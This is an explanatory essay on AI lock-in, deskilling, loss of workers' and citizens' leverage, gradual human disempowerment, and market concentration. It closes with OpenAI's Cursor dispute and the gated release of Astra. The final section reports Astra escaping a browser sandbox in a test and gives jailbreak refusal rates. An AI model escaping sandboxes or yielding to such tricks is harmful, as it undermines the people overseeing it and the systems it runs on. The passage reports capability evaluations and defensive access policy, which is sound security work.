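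Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma have exceptions. Doctors foresaw the harm from lead in petrol and warned about it in the 1920s, when it was new, but companies sold it for decades anyway. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. These gases were in use all over the world, yet governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them and later phased most of them out. This was much easier because manufacturers could make substitutes that worked in much the same way. The dilemma is worst when a technology's effects take years to appear and it has no close substitute.

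AI fits the first of these conditions quite well. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, expect some of AI's largest environmental effects to come from its role in farming, energy and other infrastructure, more than from the electricity and water it uses. They list path dependence among the mechanisms that worsen these effects, and acknowledge that the effects are still hard to quantify. Developers also replace their models every few months, so researchers often finish measuring a model's effects after most people have stopped using it.

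### When wider use makes the work worse

Arthur assumed that a technology improves as more people adopt it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, asks what happens if it gets worse and people still can't leave. The model contrasts people who check what an AI system gives them with people who delegate, meaning that they accept its output with little or no checking. The payoff from delegating is

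U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n

where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the gain from working the same way as others. Arthur's coordination gain is still there, but P falls as n rises. Hila gives two reasons for the fall: errors that nobody catches spread from one piece of work to the next, and people who stop checking become worse at it. (The equation has quality fall with every new user, whereas the text says it may rise at first and fall only past some threshold.)

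An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose 100 people can each do a task carefully by hand, which is worth 4 to them, or delegate it. Delegating is worth the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes, plus a coordination gain of 0.025 for each person who delegates. The effort is 2, and quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.06 for each person who delegates. If all 100 delegate, quality falls to 4, so the work itself is worth only 2, half as much as careful work. But the coordination gain adds 2.5, which brings the total to 4.5, so no one has a reason to go back to working by hand. Without the coordination gain, delegation would have stopped spreading after about 33 people, with quality still at 8.

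Hila also describes the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish, but everyone does worse if all are selfish than if none are. For example, two consultants might earn 3 each when both check their reports. If one stops checking, she can take on more clients and earn 4, while her slower rival earns 1. If both stop, clients learn to distrust them and they earn 2 each. Each earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to go back to earning 3.

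Careful workers may suffer from other people's delegation even if they never lose a client. Puffert describes a similar problem among farmers who use predatory insects to control pests. Pesticide drifts over from the neighbours' fields and kills the insects, so the method works only if the whole neighbourhood adopts it. A researcher who checks everything herself has a similar problem if she must rely on reports that others didn't check. Pesticides have sometimes lost their dominance when pests became resistant to them, and Hila likewise expects mass delegation to become unstable if errors pile up.

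Delegation need not take over completely. In one of Hila's alternatives, a stubborn minority of people keep checking because they want to understand their work or don't trust the machine. In another, employers and professional bodies require people to disclose their use of AI, record their sources and submit to audits.

The paper has no data, and its assumption that quality falls is open to doubt. AI systems have improved very quickly, and a better model can raise the quality of results even as its users get worse at spotting errors. Those users would hardly be trapped, since they would be staying because the tool was good. But they would still struggle to manage without the tool if they had lost the skill.

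### What happens to people's skills

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI software that highlights possible growths, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared 19 experienced doctors' unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

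This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the fall, such as a change in the patients or the doctors' workload between the two periods. Another cause is more plausible because even the examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than the same doctors had found without AI a few months earlier. Either the doctors lost more skill in three months than the software could make up for, which would be remarkably fast for people who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies, or something else had also changed. The results came out almost four years after the centres installed the software, the kind of delay that worried Collingridge.

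Pilots have used automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. If AI has similar effects, people may lose the ability to judge a situation before they lose the ability to carry out the steps.

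Other experiments have looked at people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students maths problems to practise. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on these problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

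The two learning experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, because participants were randomly assigned to use the AI. But they were short, and they measured what people failed to learn rather than what they forgot. None of the four studies tested how quickly people recover a skill once they resume practising it. If a few weeks is enough, an experienced doctor's dependence on AI is easy to reverse. Replacing people who never learned the job would take much longer.

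### The missing juniors

Most professions train people by giving them the easy work first. Junior lawyers read through documents and junior programmers fix small bugs, and these are among the tasks that employers are most tempted to hand to AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how managers could see AI produce work that looks good enough and conclude that they have replaced the skill behind it as well as the output. They would stop hiring, and costs would fall. But fewer people would learn the trade and experienced staff would pass on less of their undocumented knowledge, and neither loss would show up in the accounts.

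A hypothetical engineering firm has 40 senior engineers, two of whom retire each year, and training a beginner to senior level takes ten years. The firm replaces all its juniors with AI, and for several years it makes more money. If it starts hiring beginners again in year ten, it still has 20 seniors to train them, and they will be ready in year twenty, just as the last of the original seniors leaves. If it waits until year fifteen, it will go five years with no senior engineers. Returning to manual work would have been fairly easy early on, but it gets harder every year even though the AI system never changes.

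A single firm can avoid this by hiring engineers that somebody else trained, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. That can't work for an entire industry. Universities and governments could pay for the training instead, although ten years of supervised practice is hard to reproduce in a classroom.

Rohde's paper synthesises other people's work, so it doesn't show how far this has gone. It cites companies such as Salesforce, which said AI had reduced its need to hire in engineering and customer service, but acknowledges that such examples don't prove one-for-one replacement. It also relies on a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how useful AI is now, but it does show that people can misjudge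 how much a tool helps them. Managers deciding whether to keep their juniors may make the same mistake. Juniors who learn with AI could also turn out to be good at supervising it. The profession would then survive in a different form, but it still couldn't work without AI.

### Depending on AI and depending on a supplier

An organization can depend on AI in general or on a particular supplier. A hospital that could change AI suppliers over a weekend still depends on AI in general if none of its doctors can read scans unaided. Another hospital, whose doctors can read scans unaided, depends on its supplier if all its records are in that company's format. Open-weight models would help the second hospital, because it could run one itself, but they would only give the first more ways to go on using AI. Suppliers' power over customers comes mainly from dependence on a particular supplier, while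 the difficulty of returning to older ways of working comes mainly from dependence on AI in general.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection applies much better to switching AI suppliers than to giving up AI. A rival AI company can offer to convert the hospital's records for free and charge for its service later, just as the owner of B could pay its first users. But nobody owns the practice of working without AI, so no company would profit from paying thousands of hospitals to retrain their doctors. Professional bodies, unions or governments might pay for the retraining, but they would have to start while enough people still knew how to teach the work.

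## What people lose when their work is needed less

An organisation that comes to rely on AI usually relies less on its staff. They may keep their jobs and pay, but they lose some leverage because the organisation can carry on for longer without them.

Suppose a factory makes 100 units a day and its workers strike for ten days. If machines can sustain 20% of output without them, the owner loses 800 units. If machines can sustain 90%, the owner loses 100. Over a year of 250 working days, the first owner could grant a pay rise worth 3.2 units a day without losing more than the strike would have taken, while the second could grant only 0.4. The workers give up ten days' wages either way, but in the second case they can win only an eighth as much.

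Workers can lose leverage before any of them loses a job. The second owner in this example might keep every worker because the machines can run alone for two weeks but not for a year.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this reasoning to governments in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays about AI that could replace most human labour. Leaders cannot have an economy or an army without people, which gives people bargaining power. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because they bring in profits or taxes, and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. On this view, a state builds schools largely because educated people earn more and pay more tax.

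### How people have used their leverage

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Elites could promise the poor more money, but the poor knew the payments might stop once the threat of revolt had passed. The vote made the promise believable because it let the poor keep claiming the money after that.

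Suppose a poor family has an income of 3 a year and expects 5 a year after a revolution, but a revolution is possible only about one year in ten. If the elite raises the family's income to 8 in those years and leaves it at 3 in the others, the family averages 3.5 a year and is still better off revolting when it can. If the family gets the vote and uses it to raise its income to 6 every year, it has no reason to revolt. But if a revolution were possible every year, the elite could prevent one by keeping the family's income a little above 5, without giving anyone the vote. In this model, an occasional threat of revolution is more likely to lead to democracy than a constant one, and without any threat the elite has no reason to give anything up.

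Britain's Reform Act of 1832 came soon after the Swing riots, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines across southern England. Aidt and Franck (2015) found that areas close to the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. The labourers' leverage was different from that of strikers, because the machines had taken over much of their winter work. Caprettini and Voth (2020) found more unrest in parishes that had the machines. So people whose work is no longer needed can still frighten a government, at least while it relies on other people to stop them. The labourers gained very little, since the Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men with property.

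Fear of revolution doesn't explain every extension of the vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argued that many in the British elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians to spend less on patronage and more on public goods such as clean water. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although they did not serve in the army and were very unlikely to start a revolution.

Mass armies gave ordinary men another source of leverage. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) found that countries that fought the First World War with mass armies raised taxes on the rich far more than countries that stayed out. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Supporters of such taxes argued that a state that conscripted poor men to fight should also conscript the wealth of the rich. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to all adult men,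 about 40% of whom had lacked it before the war.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) traced the rise and fall of these armies to technology. Railways let states move and feed millions of soldiers, and precision weapons later made armies of that size less useful. Many rich countries then ended conscription without taking the vote away from anyone, which suggests people can keep a right after the need that helped them win it is gone. But top tax rates fell in most of these countries, and their governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers. AI could reduce the need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers at the same time.

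The samurai show what can happen to a group that a state no longer needs. They had lived on hereditary stipends in return for military service, until conscripts replaced them. In 1876 the Japanese government made them exchange the stipends for bonds, which soon lost value to inflation. Samurai in Satsuma rebelled the next year, and the conscript army defeated them. The peasants who now did the fighting had to wait to be rewarded with the vote, which Japan did not give to all men until 1925.

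Being needed does not guarantee power either. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce almost everywhere. English peasants gradually won higher wages and their freedom from serfdom, but in much of eastern Europe landlords eventually responded to the shortage by tying peasants to the land. Landlords needed workers in both places, but peasants gained leverage only where they could leave or refuse.

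### Garfinkel's bet against democracy

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) used Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to ask what automation might do to democracy. In a farming society, the elite's wealth is mostly land, which the poor can easily seize and divide. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefit from tax-funded schools, because they need educated workers. Industry therefore gave elites less reason to fear democracy, while crowded cities and mass armies made refusing it riskier by making revolts more dangerous.

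Garfinkel thinks widespread automation would reverse both changes. If machines did nearly all the work, striking or resisting conscription would achieve nothing, and the state could use machines to put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class living on welfare payments might vote for radical redistribution, and the rich would no longer get a more productive workforce in return. Garfinkel compares the present to a valley between industrialisation and automation where conditions happen to suit democracy.

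Garfinkel also points out that democracy has been rare. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Other trends have lasted for centuries and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. But Christianity, Islam and the state have spread for much longer without a reversal. Garfinkel doesn't count how often long trends reverse, so his examples are very little evidence of the odds. Judging by rarity alone, he would bet against democracy, but he finds the answer less clear once he considers the economic theories.

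### What oil money does to governments

Oil lets us test part of this theory, because it gives governments money that most of their people didn't help produce. *The Intelligence Curse* compares a future economy run by AI to a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. Better schools don't bring in more oil money, so the government has less reason to build them.

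Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be stronger than that of oil. Oil eventually runs out, so rulers have some reason to prepare for life without it, and until then they need people to run the ministries and the army. Drago and Laine suggest it would be a warning sign that the change had begun if rich countries started to get as large a share of their revenue from AI companies and those companies' corporate customers as oil states get from oil. Taxes on all companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

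But oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had 109 infant deaths per thousand in 2010, and most of its people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan fought a rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s. Drago and Laine reply that AI would help rulers detect and defeat such threats, and that a ruler who shares money out of fear can stop when the fear passes.

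Political scientists have argued for years about whether oil keeps autocracies in power. Ross (2015), reviewing hundreds of studies, found robust evidence that it makes them more durable. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had objected that countries with oil may differ from others in ways that would have favoured dictatorship anyway. They followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no such effect of oil.

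In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the effect did not appear until around 1980. In most of the earlier years, governments had little oil money to misuse. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as fast. Most resource-rich states did become more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress over the same period, so Andersen and Ross rejected the argument that this trend showed oil to be harmless.

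If oil money props up autocracies, losing it should weaken them. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests became more common, as the theory predicts. Other events that coincided with the peaks could explain these changes, but Andersen and colleagues think this is unlikely.

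Researchers still disagree about how oil affects democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil tends to go with less democracy, but that the link varies a lot between regions and kinds of institution. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, consider the question unresolved, partly because researchers have measured oil income badly.

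The most relevant finding for existing democracies is more hopeful. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Their explanation is that citizens who already have courts, elections and a free press can watch what the government does with the money. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person.

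This is a good reason to doubt that AI revenue alone would destroy an established democracy. But few democracies have relied on a resource for most of their revenue, and Norway still needed its nurses, police officers and soldiers after it found oil. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if a government stopped needing such workers too.

The study's theory also suggests a difference between oil and AI. Wiens and colleagues argue that rulers make concessions to taxpayers who can hide their money or take it abroad. An oilfield can't move, but an AI company can threaten to build its next data centre in another country. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would still have to bargain, but mostly with those companies.

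### How a loss in one place causes losses elsewhere

*Gradual Disempowerment* takes the argument beyond governments and their revenue. It makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them this way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
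3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift the same way, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

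The economy is the easiest case to follow. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Farmers and baristas supply coffee because other people can pay for it, and most of those people can pay because they work. If AI did the work, businesses would gradually produce less for former workers and more for whoever had the money. People might be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid them for land and energy.

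Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI could keep such a custom going without human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The example is weaker than it looks, because Sydney first spread by amusing and alarming people, so its survival still depended on human taste.

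States depend on people for taxes and staff. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and they may do so if the government mistreats their families. Automating their work would remove this check on the government.

When people use one of these systems to repair another, they rely more on a system that AI is also weakening. Suppose people lose their wages and vote for a tax on AI companies that pays everyone an income. They are no longer poor, but they now depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. If they ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains control over what they read. If they give voters more power over the state to prevent it from abusing that control, whoever can sway voters gains power too.

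The same connections can also work in people's favour. In the nineteenth century, British workers used strikes and demonstrations to win the vote, and then used the vote to win better legal protection for strikes. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how losses could build up, but it doesn't measure how strong these connections are or how quickly AI would weaken them. Without those measurements, we can't tell whether losses would build up faster than people could reverse them.

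### What has happened to workers so far

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their study of American employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version, published a year earlier, used payroll records and found a relative fall of 13%, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. Technology companies had overhired during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which also hurt young programmers. The first version tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firms.

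*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. It found that AI chatbots had essentially no effect on either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The data stop in 2024, before AI agents were common.

Both results could be right, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of anyone it already employs. Together they suggest that AI has hurt some young people's prospects but has not made most work less necessary. The share of American output that goes to workers has slipped since about 2000, but most of the decline happened long before chatbots.

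None of these figures directly measures workers' leverage. A better measure would be the share of normal output that firms can sustain during a strike, and whether that share is rising. Hollywood's writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, so the studios evidently didn't think the AI available then could replace them.

### When one task still needs a person

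Machines that can do 90% of a factory's tasks can't necessarily sustain 90% of its output. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a day, and each unit requires ten tasks, nine of which machines can do. If the people who do the tenth go on strike, output falls to zero. These workers have more leverage than the whole workforce had before automation.

About 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas in October 2024, and after three days their employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years. The union then used its leverage to win limits on the port machines most likely to reduce that leverage.

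This weakens the argument, because extensive automation could leave some workers with more bargaining power. But their power does little for workers whose tasks machines already do, unless the two groups act together. It also gives employers a strong reason to automate the last task or find another way around it. American air traffic controllers probably thought nobody could replace them when they went on strike in 1981. The government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept well over half the scheduled flights going with supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work.

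*Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. If that is right, rising wages today would be poor evidence that workers are safe. The argument is also hard to test, because for many years a world heading for the collapse would look just like one where people permanently keep some essential tasks.

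People may also prefer a human for some jobs that a machine could do. Drago and Laine argue that demand alone won't keep human teachers employed. Most parents would like a human teacher, but parents without wages may not be able to pay for the school, and a state that doesn't need educated workers may not be willing to. This argument assumes that the state cares only about its revenue and its hold on power. If parents can still vote out a government that closes schools, that government has a reason to keep them open.

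### Can votes and property outlast economic need?

Pensioners are good evidence that voters can keep political influence after their work is no longer needed. They do little paid work and are too old to be conscripted, yet politicians in most democracies are very reluctant to offend them. Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. Most workers have no such guarantee for their wages.

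However, pensioners live among people who work. Many have children with jobs, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire one day. In a country where hardly anyone worked, people without jobs would have no such group to take their side. The citizens of the Gulf oil states come closest to this situation. Many live well on public money and public jobs, but none can vote out their ruler.

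Property rights have protected some people long after their services stopped being needed. British landowning families stopped raising their own armies centuries ago, but Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England. The samurai's stipends were also a kind of property, but the samurai lost them within a decade of the change of government. One difference is that the landowners sat in Parliament and helped write the laws that protected them, while the samurai as a class had no such power over the new government. Property also protects people in proportion to how much they own, so it doesn't help someone who lives on wages.

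### Living on capital instead of wages

If AI moves income from labour to capital, people could replace lost wages with income from capital they own. Suppose 100 households produce 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. AI then triples output to 300, but the share going to wages falls to 10%, so a household with average wages and no capital goes from 0.6 units to 0.3. If all the households own equal shares of the capital before and after the change, each goes from 1 unit to 3.

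Wide ownership could therefore prevent poverty very effectively, if people get to keep what they own. But shareholders can't go on strike, and a government or a controlling owner can seize or dilute their shares. Taking away someone's ability to work is much harder, except through slavery or serfdom. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people could live comfortably on capital or redistribution, but expects them to have less and less say in economic decisions.

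Without wide ownership, existing fortunes would become harder to challenge. *The Intelligence Curse* points out that rich people today often struggle to turn money into results, because talented workers are rare, hard to recognise and attached to their own ideas. AI workers would have none of these drawbacks, and anyone who could pay for the computing power could run as many copies as they liked. Founders with a good idea but little money would then find it much harder to beat established companies. Drago and Laine expect whoever holds capital when this happens to keep a permanent advantage. They also doubt that governments would redistribute wealth, citing Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which attributes large falls in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

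Scheidel's history suggests that fortunes are hard to redistribute once they have formed. Norway had an easier task because it claimed its oil for the public before private fortunes formed around it. Timing also matters for workers, who can demand a share of the capital much more effectively while a strike still costs the owner 80 units a day than once it costs only 10.

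## Who controls the models, chips and data centres

Anyone who hopes to live on capital in an AI economy would need a share of the things AI runs on, and a few companies own most of them. Nvidia supplies about nine-tenths of the specialised chips in AI data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about two-thirds of the world market for making chips to other companies' designs. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the computing power that other businesses use.

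The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the leading AI developers form a small group. In early 2023, newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection seemed ready to displace the established companies. Two years later, the main developers were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft had backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had backed Anthropic.

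### Why supply tends to concentrate

Developing a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs much less. Suppose two companies each spend $6 billion a year developing equally good models, and each customer uses another $60 a year of computing power. A company with 100 million customers spends $120 a year on each and can make a profit by charging $12 a month. A company with 10 million customers spends $660 a year on each and would have to charge more than $55 a month.

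In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described these economies of scale. They also described economies of scope, which arise because one general model can serve lawyers, programmers and translators. They found fierce competition between the leading developers, but warned that the market could tip towards a few of them. They also worried about companies that control several stages of supply. For example, a company that owns both data centres and a model could charge rival developers high prices for computing power.

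AI costs more to provide than ordinary software because every answer uses chips and electricity. AI Now claimed in 2025 that AI companies lost money on every user they gained, and that no profitable use was in sight. If that were still true, more customers would mean bigger losses. At $4 a month, each company in the example would lose another $12 a year on every new customer. But customers have since shown that they will pay a lot for AI. The investor Tunguz wrote in April 2026 that Cursor, a programming tool that offers other companies' models, had reached $2 billion in annualised revenue. That doesn't mean Cursor is profitable, though, and heavy losses can also concentrate a market, since only companies with rich backers survive them.

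Revenue also pays for research, which improves the model and attracts more customers. This is part of the feedback loop that Clarke and Whittlestone described, and its strength depends on how cheaply others can copy the result. One way to copy a model is *distillation*, training a new model on an existing model's answers. This gives the follower some of the original's abilities without access to its parameters or training data. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own model, Grok. Distillation helps followers keep up, but it also gives leading developers a reason to control who uses their models.

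Supplies of chips and electricity are hard to expand quickly because factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. Companies that ordered early can therefore rent capacity to those that didn't. Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models, agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division $150 million a month until 2029 for chips in its Colossus 2 data centre, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX had merged with xAI, so Reflection was renting from a competitor. After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

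Reflection's rent is $1.8 billion a year, about 0.25% of what the largest companies plan to invest. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

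AI Now argues that the big technology companies will benefit from building data centres even if AI disappoints. That seems too confident, because they could lose a lot of money on data centres that nobody wants to rent. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s ruined many investors, but the tracks were still useful, and stronger companies took over many of the weaker lines. A crash in AI could also leave data centres with fewer owners than before.

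### Prices, terms and access

A supplier in a strong position can raise its prices, dictate how customers use its product, or stop supplying them. How much it can charge depends on the alternatives. Suppose a rival offers an equally good model for $100,000 a year, and switching would cost a customer $30,000. The current supplier can charge almost $130,000 this year before the customer would save money by leaving. A supplier may also combine a price rise with a new feature. AI Now cites Google, which added AI to its office software for business customers in 2025 and charged them more.

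Competition does less to limit restrictive terms of use when rival suppliers all impose the same ones. Developers commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model, so a customer who objects gains little by switching. Technical standards can also restrict customers. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, so a developer switching to another company's chips may have to rewrite a lot of code.

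A supplier that can withdraw access has leverage over its customers, especially those that can't easily switch. A company that has built its product around a particular model may have to agree to new terms that it could refuse if it were able to change models in an afternoon.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Programmers who use Cursor can choose between models from several developers. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune (2026).

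On 28 August, OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any future models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It says Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that xAI also broke OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice in the contract, which came to 76 days.

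IDC, a market research company, thought distillation was a real risk. Cursor could produce many answers to programming problems, and its new owner was developing a competing model. But nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models, and cutting it off would help Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to cut Cursor off in addition to its stated concern, and an outsider can't tell how much each mattered.

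Programmers would still have had some choice. They could have used OpenAI's existing models in Cursor through their own accounts, and Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. But Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude models for Windsurf, another programming tool, when OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor differently partly because it needed SpaceX's computing power.

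OpenAI never carried out its threat. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that when 12 November came, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the deal keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, adds newer ones, including OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and strengthens protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. The companies have not disclosed the financial terms.

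OpenAI got stricter terms after threatening to withdraw access, which is some evidence that the threat gave it leverage. SpaceX also had leverage, because it owned a popular tool, a rival model and enough computing power to rent to other developers. A small company with none of these would have been in a much weaker position. The programmers kept their access, but for three months they didn't know whether they would, and they had no part in the negotiations.

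### Who may use Astra's hacking abilities?

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are harder to judge because they also protect people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, after a hardened browser opened a file, Astra escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

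OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's general release two days later. OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, then widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

The case for restricting access is that safeguards in the model aren't reliable enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other systems that may catch some of the remaining 8.5%, but an attacker can keep trying. Organisations such as hospitals also need time to install repairs. If trusted defenders get the abilities first, they can fix flaws before criminals find them.

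Some evidence suggests that early access helps. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that fixes for all four have been published. A separate review of 27 software projects used models from OpenAI and other developers. Of the 88 possible flaws that the software's maintainers checked, 95% were genuine.

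But the restrictions make defence harder for people outside the programmes. OpenAI admits that its safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that they may also interrupt work unrelated to security. The problem is most serious for people who maintain open-source software without a large company's budget. Large companies depend on these maintainers' code, so a flaw in it can put many people at risk.

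OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised model, on 5 November and gave it only to members of its highest tier, Daybreak Red (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricting the model gives defenders a useful head start. But he argues that the companies best able to pay for vetted access get the protection, while independent maintainers have to cope with the flaws that automated tools find.

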